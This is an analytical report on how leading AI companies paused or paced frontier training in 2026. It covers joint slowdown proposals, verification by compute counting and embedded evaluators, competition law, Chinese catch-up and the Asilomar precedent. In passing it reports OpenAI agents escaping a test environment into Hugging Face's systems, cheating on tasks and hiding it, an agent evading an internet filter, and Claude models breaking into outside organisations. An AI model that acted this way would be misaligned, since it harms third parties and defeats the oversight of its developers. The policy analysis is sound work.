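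Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that Calvin listed nine of Anthropic's actions over the past year, including enormous purchases of computing power, a secret team designing its own chips, and changes to its safety commitments. He argued that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's employees would have called it proof of greed. Amodei's list and Calvin's can both be accurate, because a company may delay one product for safety while developing the next as fast as it can.

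### OpenAI's halts in August and September

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Martin writes that the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they did.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, or reward-based training, intended to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

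OpenAI paused more work in September in response to things its own models had done. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stop running them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

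OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved it after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This decision is stronger evidence of restraint than the two training pauses, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell. Customers did not wait long for a replacement, since Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 came out within two months.

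Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these halts hurt a company. OpenAI was doing well against Anthropic in the quarter that included both training pauses, if thezvi is right. The pauses could still have reduced sales later, since a company that stops training in August may not notice the effect for months.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the summer's pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of the rival companies signed in July. One of them was Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked that next time the companies act "before there's any absurd loss of control events". The agents' break-in is the more likely cause of the pauses, though the statement may have made a pause easier to defend inside the company.

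### Anthropic's two slowdowns

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. It suspended some of its pre-release security testing and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning to add live monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. These steps must have had some commercial cost, since they took staff away from work that brings in customers, but Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 three weeks after the report.

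Amodei announced the second slowdown on 30 November. Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Amodei said the company wanted better security and more confidence that the model would act as people intended, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

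UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company used the pause to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for part of the delay.

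Anthropic told investors in a filing of 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the purpose was to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft. Stolen weights could let criminals use a dangerous model without safeguards, but they could also give a competitor the results of years of work. Anthropic would therefore have had a commercial reason to improve its security even if it cared nothing about public safety.

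Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule, and none will see pretraining begin. The essay still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It also points out that the company's products came out as usual, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and that the company could not have sold the delayed model for some time.

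Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, given how closely matched the American companies are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had just spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a delay of a given length gives up more progress than it would have a year earlier. However, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thought this figure was slightly too low, and it depends on an uncertain model of how AI research will speed up. But research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what it learns when pretraining starts, so delaying one run by six weeks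 delays overall progress by much less.

Anthropic made a second promise in the essay: for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable, although it may use it for safety work. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. That is more than the pretraining delay would achieve, because the wait applies again to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the dangerous stage, which would make the total wait 12 weeks.

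Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major share index was adding it, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. Still, investors evidently did not regard six weeks as a serious loss. In September, by contrast, AI shares fell after Amodei, Altman and other leaders called for the whole industry to slow down, perhaps because investors expected an industry-wide slowdown to last much longer. If so, investors may tolerate a short pause by one company but not the longer restraint that would do more for safety.

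### Competition, profit and belief

Anthropic's IPO filing contains some of the best evidence that rivalry affects its decisions. The company warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. A company may exaggerate such dangers because a long list of risks protects it from lawsuits, but this warning specifically mentions competitors. Anthropic also acknowledges that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. According to thezvi, the company also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. Anthropic is thus telling investors that it must do this work to compete, even though the work might outpace its safety checks.

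A company with no rivals would still be tempted to hurry, because it would earn money sooner. But it could wait without losing customers to a better model. Rivalry therefore adds the most pressure when customers can switch easily and several companies are closely matched, which describes the market of 2026 fairly well.

Microsoft and Amazon show that a large company can make money from AI without trying to lead. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the heads of both companies have said they are comfortable with others building the best models. Both companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit whichever of the two is ahead. But both are still trying to build frontier models of their own, and a company that is behind has an obvious reason to say that leading does not matter.

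The companies' pauses are as hard to interpret as their haste. Siegler suggests several reasons other than safety why they might have slowed down in August 2026: to control spending before selling shares, because they were short of computing power, or because they hoped new rules would shut out smaller competitors. He also takes seriously the possibility that they were frightened by what their models could do. The incidents support this last explanation best for OpenAI, which paused soon after its agents misbehaved. They explain less about Anthropic's decision in November, which responded to no single event and came 11 days after the company completed its sale of shares.

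Amodei gives three reasons for refusing to stop: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Only the first reason is about rivals, and those rivals are governments. Someone who accepted the other two would want to continue even if every competitor had agreed to wait. Amodei does blame commercial competition for some of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

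For this reason thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by all the relevant parties. If he would, then Anthropic is continuing because he fears what others will do. thezvi suspects he would not, and complains that Amodei has never properly explained why he is confident the company can build such systems safely, or how it would find out in time if it could not.

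## Can rival AI developers slow down together?

Amodei wants all the leading developers to slow down at the same time, though he rejects an indefinite pause. When he proposed this in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Voicing support required little of them, and Google went on to release four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

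An open letter in 2023 asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from ones that weak.

### Five proposals

Employees, executives and the White House put forward five joint proposals between July and November 2026.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What would happen to a company that refused |
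|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing yet; the signatories want tools for slowing automated AI research | Left open | Left open |
| Three-step plan, 12 September | The rate of "unchecked" progress, at a level the companies would agree | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Nothing, unless governments made the steps compulsory |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing; the companies promise to control how their models behave | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing |
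| Five principles for a law, 30 November | The use of new models to build their successors, and progress beyond set safety thresholds | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government could block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's limits, 30 November | How far AI may exceed human abilities | Left open | Left open |

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement did not commit anyone to a particular speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, a signatory, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

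Amodei's September plan was more specific about verification. As a first step, each company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. The team would report incidents, check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it.

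Amodei's supporters did not all mean the same thing by slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would do little about Amodei's main worry that companies are using AI to build better AI before anyone outside sees it.

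President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main clauses. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and a committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both comply while meeting very different standards.

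Amodei went further on 30 November and asked Congress for a law. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. In the best-known part of the plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop a more capable one, and an agency could extend the wait. He likened this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company trained a leading model every four months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of that research for about three-quarters of the time before its successor arrived. Companies could still use older models for the research, so it would slow down without stopping.

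Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. They argued that people could lose control of a system whose abilities far exceeded human understanding, even if it shared their aims. They therefore want a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities, though that limit could rise as safety techniques improved. A company would also have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve.

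The two companies differ most over whether the law should require restraint. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* contrasts Amodei's call for binding law with OpenAI's reliance on common standards and coordination between developers. Under OpenAI's approach, a company could refuse to take part, but willing companies could start immediately instead of waiting for Congress to pass the law Amodei wants.

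### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

Martin describes the companies' situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough to make them slow down, the situation is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI complained of a similar problem with its September pause, saying it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Whether rivals can slow down together therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone can verify that each developer is holding back.

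Embedded evaluators are the most developed answer. They can see training plans, internal messages and incident reports that never reach the public, and Amodei expects them to find out whether a company follows its stated practices. thezvi thinks the companies have already fallen short of the promise. They have let evaluators in, but without an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because such access is expensive and annoying to provide. One possible remedy is to let evaluators see everything relevant but tell rivals only whether the company has kept to the limit. The company would still have to trust the evaluators, and its rivals would have to trust the evaluators' judgement.

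Written risk reports are easier to manipulate. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety document to comply with a California law and another for its own use.

Computing power, usually called compute, is easier to count. A company trains a model on a known number of chips, each of which can do only so many calculations a second. Suppose 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company keeps them busy 40 per cent of the time for 30 days. The total is

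100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

An inspector who knew how many chips a company had could estimate its largest possible training run. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments, so an inspector also needs to know how a company is using them. Better methods also let a company get more from the same number of operations, so a cap that is strict one year might be loose the next. A limit on compute would work better if evaluators inside the company could check how it used its chips.

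The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. A rule like that needs a measure of capability that all the companies accept, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

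perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "unhappiness" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word the same probability, since 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Testers can correct for this by calculating the score per letter instead of per token, as long as they test every model on the same text.

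Pachocki also admits that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model given an hour to reason may solve a problem it would otherwise fail, even though it predicts text no better than before. A company close to an agreed limit could therefore keep making its model more capable in ways that perplexity does not capture. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An independent tester could solve that problem by measuring perplexity on a secret set of texts, but this would still miss the gains from reasoning.

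### When an agreement to wait breaks the law

Developers who agree to slow down together may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by their effects. A company may delay its own model for any reason. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would release a model before March, their customers would lose the benefit of competition between them, and a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output.

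Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow down. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled the case without admitting guilt. Rivals can agree to wait because waiting saves them money, while the delay harms the public.

Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

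In *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett identified this as one of the main obstacles to a joint halt. Under their scheme, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work. Its rivals would learn of the result, pause related work of their own, and resume only when they had adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to arrange this, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test and pause.

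A legal duty to delay would avoid the competition-law problem because each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its competitors. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition claims. The Defense Production Act set a precedent by giving companies a defence against such claims when they joined certain voluntary agreements that the government had approved. In either case, an official could check that the delay served the public. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, since US courts generally protect joint requests to government.

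Altman says developers can start building public confidence without "an anti-trust exemption or legislation", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. His example is the safety case, a reasoned argument that a training run will be safe. OpenAI now prepares one before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, and he hopes rivals will develop their own.

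Amodei, however, says that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The two are probably talking about different kinds of coordination. Companies that share a testing method can still compete on speed, price and quality, so a court would have less reason to object. Agreeing on a release date or a cap on training would remove some of that competition. Companies can therefore coordinate in the legally easier ways without new law, but those ways slow them down the least.

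### Companies that stay out

A joint slowdown would lose some of its value if a capable developer refused to join. Meta's position is mixed. Its chief scientist signed the July statement, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord and called it "a significant positive step". But in mid-September, according to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns. His two positions are compatible because the accord does not limit anyone's pace.

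Google did not break a promise by releasing its four models either, because Hassabis had only supported a general idea and no agreement limited how often Google could release models. A rival that saw those launches might still have concluded that supporters of pacing would not hold back.

Open-weight models pose a different problem because their weights are published. An embedded evaluator cannot track the copies, and a waiting period cannot stop outsiders from using them to develop other models. A government with the power Amodei proposes could prevent publication at home but not abroad. A slowdown might still be worthwhile if open-weight models were well behind the best private ones, because the most dangerous capabilities would remain in a few companies that inspectors could visit.

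Nvidia also has an interest in the argument, because it sells chips to many of these developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, writes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI.

### Would Chinese developers catch up?

The most common argument against an American slowdown is that China would continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

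The newsletter ChinaTalk has tried to work out what would happen, starting from the fact that Chinese developers get part of their progress from American ones. They use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can also wait a few months and buy training material for much less than American companies paid, and they benefit from published research, leaked ideas and sometimes theft. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader.

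Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, judging by public release dates. ChinaTalk adds roughly two months to the American lead because American companies often wait before releasing their best models.

ChinaTalk estimates how much the followers gain by starting with figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on past trends, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole saves the followers a little more than 6.5 months. It concedes that the evidence on distillation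 is useful but scarce.

It then considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the US restricts what goes into AI development, such as companies' compute or their freedom to automate research with AI. ChinaTalk expects this to remove a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds about 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about 3.25 months of their lead, and those that gave up three-quarters would lose 6.5, roughly the whole gap that remains after distillation. But Chinese developers would have less to copy as they caught up, so the real loss might be smaller.

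In the other scenario, companies develop models at full speed but delay releasing them for longer safety tests. Suppose the delay is six months, about as much time as drafting saves Chinese developers. They would then be learning from models six months older, and the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change, or might even widen. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. The delay would do little about the danger of AI improving itself inside the companies, though it would make outsiders safer from misuse of untested models.

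The conclusion depends on Chinese developers still relying on American models and staying short of chips. If smuggling or foreign cloud services gave them many more chips, an American slowdown would shrink the American lead more. American companies are trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If those defences last, delaying a release would hold Chinese developers back less, because they would learn less from it. But the American lead should then grow towards 13 months, which would leave more room to slow down.

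ChinaTalk doubts the defences will work completely. Resellers use foreign proxies to offer access to Claude in China, and a company that hides its model's reasoning still has to show customers the code the model writes. Alibaba alone ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Claude that targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

Some people argue that Chinese developers are more efficient and would make progress on their own. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can run more experiments, and that Chinese innovations spread to American companies too. This reply is plausible for a short slowdown. Over several years, though, a country that could no longer copy the leader might spend far more on its own research, and past trends are little help in predicting how quickly that would produce results.

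ChinaTalk concludes that the US could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project also thinks it may be good to start with domestic measures, although its earlier plan put international coordination first. thezvi thinks the American lead leaves even more room to slow down than Amodei says.

Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. Such controls would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they would make his third step harder. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A government that reads the proposal this way has little reason to slow its own companies in return.

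### Do the leading companies want rules that keep others out?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to its own advantage. He said the company was largely responsible for state regulation that was harming start-ups. Complying with a rule costs large and small companies about the same in lawyers and paperwork, and large companies can afford it more easily.

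Amodei's November essay revived the complaint. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who says that rules written for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the present leaders shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, claims that the outside auditors would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to police itself, least of all under the company he thinks is winning.

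One answer is to exempt small companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects most start-ups, but it does not fully address Le Pogam's worry about companies that grow large enough to challenge the leaders.

Some of Amodei's proposals would also hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly affect whichever company is ahead, though the duty to pay for audits would weigh more on small developers. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the new law, and he opposes broad preemption, so that states could set stricter rules. A company seeking only protection from competitors would have had reason to ask for the opposite.

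These answers do not address who chooses the auditors. An evaluator picked and paid by the company it evaluates has a reason to be lenient, even without personal ties to it. Amodei's plan would let government agencies do the testing or license others to do it. Licensing would help more if the agency also assigned the tester to the company. The plan would also require regulators to follow a defined procedure before blocking a model, which offers some protection against arbitrary decisions.

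Other critics think the plan does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details of its proposal, but it is not evidence about whether the danger is real, and people with no stake in the company want stricter rules than it does.

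### What was in force by early December 2026

Congress had not limited the pace of AI development. The accord remained voluntary, and Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

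An earlier order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), was more substantial. In force since 2 June, it told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models and set up a clearing house for information on AI and cybersecurity. The government also drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept it secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. Rivals can hardly use a review to reassure one another if they cannot find out what it requires.

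States imposed the clearest legal duties. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. The White House (2026) proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws, but it had not been adopted by July.

Whether the government could act without Congress is disputed. The AI Futures Project believes it could already require American companies to slow down, with little time to prepare, but a reader replied that no law gives anyone that power. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* links to a report of a lawsuit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI.

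Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and will have Amodei's five principles, the Casar and Sanders bill and the question of preemption to consider. Trump has already rejected a slowdown and can veto any bill they pass.

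## How far does the gene-splicing case apply to AI?

Paul Berg doubted that the approach he had led at Asilomar in the 1970s would work in a field run by companies. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes his 2008 advice that publicly funded scientists should settle with the public, as early as possible, how to regulate a new technology. Once corporate scientists dominate the research, he wrote, "it will simply be too late". Companies already dominate AI, so by Berg's reasoning the time for a conference like Asilomar has passed, though people who want rules for AI still look to it.

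### From Asilomar to the AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles. Under the fifth, on avoiding races, teams developing AI should cooperate actively so that they do not cut corners on safety standards. This is a call for collective restraint, but it does not specify the standards, who would check compliance or what would happen to a team that ignored them.

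The biologists paused some of their work first and used the time to write rules, whereas in AI the principles came first and the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause did not follow until March 2023. Elon Musk spoke at the 2017 conference and signed the letter, but as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out, he then launched his own AI company. He may have decided that nobody else would wait, and in a stag hunt it is rational to proceed if you expect the others to.

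Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* presents the 1975 meeting as a model for AI because it led to rules that laboratories followed and to an industry with a good safety record. Its writer thought AI in 2023 lacked industry-wide agreement about which research was hazardous. The scientists at Asilomar were partly trying to head off legislation, and a more critical article in Harvard International Review calls for strong public regulation so that AI developers' private interests do not shape the rules in the same way.

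Blue and Hogan object to the model itself, arguing that it lets the people who stand to profit from a technology decide which of its dangers matter and leaves everyone else to react afterwards. They consider the 2017 conference worse than the original because its organisers had a financial interest in AI and dwelt on speculative catastrophes instead of existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make loss of control look less speculative than it did when they wrote, but their complaint about who decides still stands, since most proposals for pacing have come from the companies or their employees. They also put the chances of a moratorium at "slim to none", and no joint halt has followed, although OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some of their own work.

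Many organisers of the 1975 meeting met again in 2000 and agreed with the other participants that that meeting's model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. At the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argued in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises an editorial by Shobita Parthasarathy, who suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take public concerns seriously.

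An anniversary summit in February 2025 invited a broader group and included AI among its subjects. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, complains that it failed to produce a joint statement. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, participants endorsed 27 separate appeals instead. The wider range of people may have made agreement harder, which is a drawback of the openness that critics want. But the 1975 participants also had a strong reason to reach some agreement before they left, because they had a halt to lift.

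### Six points of comparison

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, makes the most detailed comparison and finds two main differences. Leading biologists raised the alarm themselves, whereas AI researchers in 2015 seldom led work on AI risk. The biologists also worried about experiments they could already do, while most preparation for AI concerned dangers at least 15 years away. Both differences have since shrunk. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI have signed a statement on pacing, and the pauses of 2026 followed things that AI models had already done.

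The remaining differences mostly concern the institutions and their incentives.

| | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, late 2026 | Restraint among AI developers is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable institutions | A small but growing number of laboratories | A handful of companies, with others months behind | Easier |
| Common funder | The NIH paid for most of the work | None | Harder |
| Money at stake | Grants and a possible patent | Billions of dollars in sales each quarter | Harder |
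| Cost of a short delay | Lost credit for some experiments | Little for a few weeks, perhaps a company's lead for several months | Harder, beyond a few weeks |
| Detecting a breach | Gossip and eventual publication | Inspectors can count chips, but companies can hide how they use a model | Easier for large training runs, harder for other work |
| Evidence about the hazard | Plausible fears but no accident | Real incidents but no catastrophe | Easier to start, harder to end |

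The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the small size of the field helped the biologists agree. Frontier AI has even fewer leaders. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about what 100,000 advanced chips can do in a month. Few companies can pay for that. However, having few leaders helps only while they stay ahead, and some of the companies behind them are in China, beyond the reach of American law.

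No single body funds AI companies the way the NIH funded biologists. The US government can still hurt an individual company. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But action against one company does not assure it that its rivals face the same rule, whereas the NIH's conditions gave biologists that assurance. The lack of a common funder may matter less for a brief halt, since biologists observed the 1974 moratorium before the NIH had any rules to enforce.

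Nobody had founded a gene-splicing company when Berg's group called for that moratorium. Genentech received its first $100,000 from a venture capital firm about two years later. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much roughly every 47 seconds, not adjusted for inflation. But money does not always work against safety. Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because the companies had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on precautions. Those companies were accepting safeguards that let them continue, which is easier than giving up sales.

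The moratorium lasted seven months. Usually only a few months separate an American AI developer from its closest rivals, so one that halted alone for that long could lose its position. If they all stopped, their ranking might not change, but each would give up improvements it could sell. They would lose fewer sales from a halt as narrow as the biologists', such as one that delayed only the use of new models to build their successors.

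A biologist who broke the moratorium would eventually have had to publish to gain credit, which might have exposed the breach. But an AI developer can secretly profit from a forbidden model by using it for its own research. Quartz notes that OpenAI withheld the details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Inspectors who counted chips might notice an illicit training run, but they probably wouldn't notice illicit use of a finished model.

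People who want AI companies to slow down can point to agents that broke into other companies' computers, while the biologists of 1974 could cite only possible harms. Such incidents make it easier to persuade developers to pause, but it may be harder to agree on when to resume. Evidence about *E. coli* accumulated because the bacterium stayed much the same from year to year, whereas each new AI model can do things its predecessor could not. A good safety record with one model is only weak evidence about the next, so a moratorium that lasts until researchers have settled the safety question might never end.

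These differences should make an agreement among AI developers easier to negotiate than to keep. Developers therefore need a law more than the biologists did, and the debate over AI law is again about the question that divided Congress in 1978.

### One national rule

Harvard and its allies asked Congress to override stricter local rules after Cambridge had stopped work that other universities could continue. AI companies are now asking for something similar. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, said on 1 December 2026 that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about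 $600 billion through 2035, but this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

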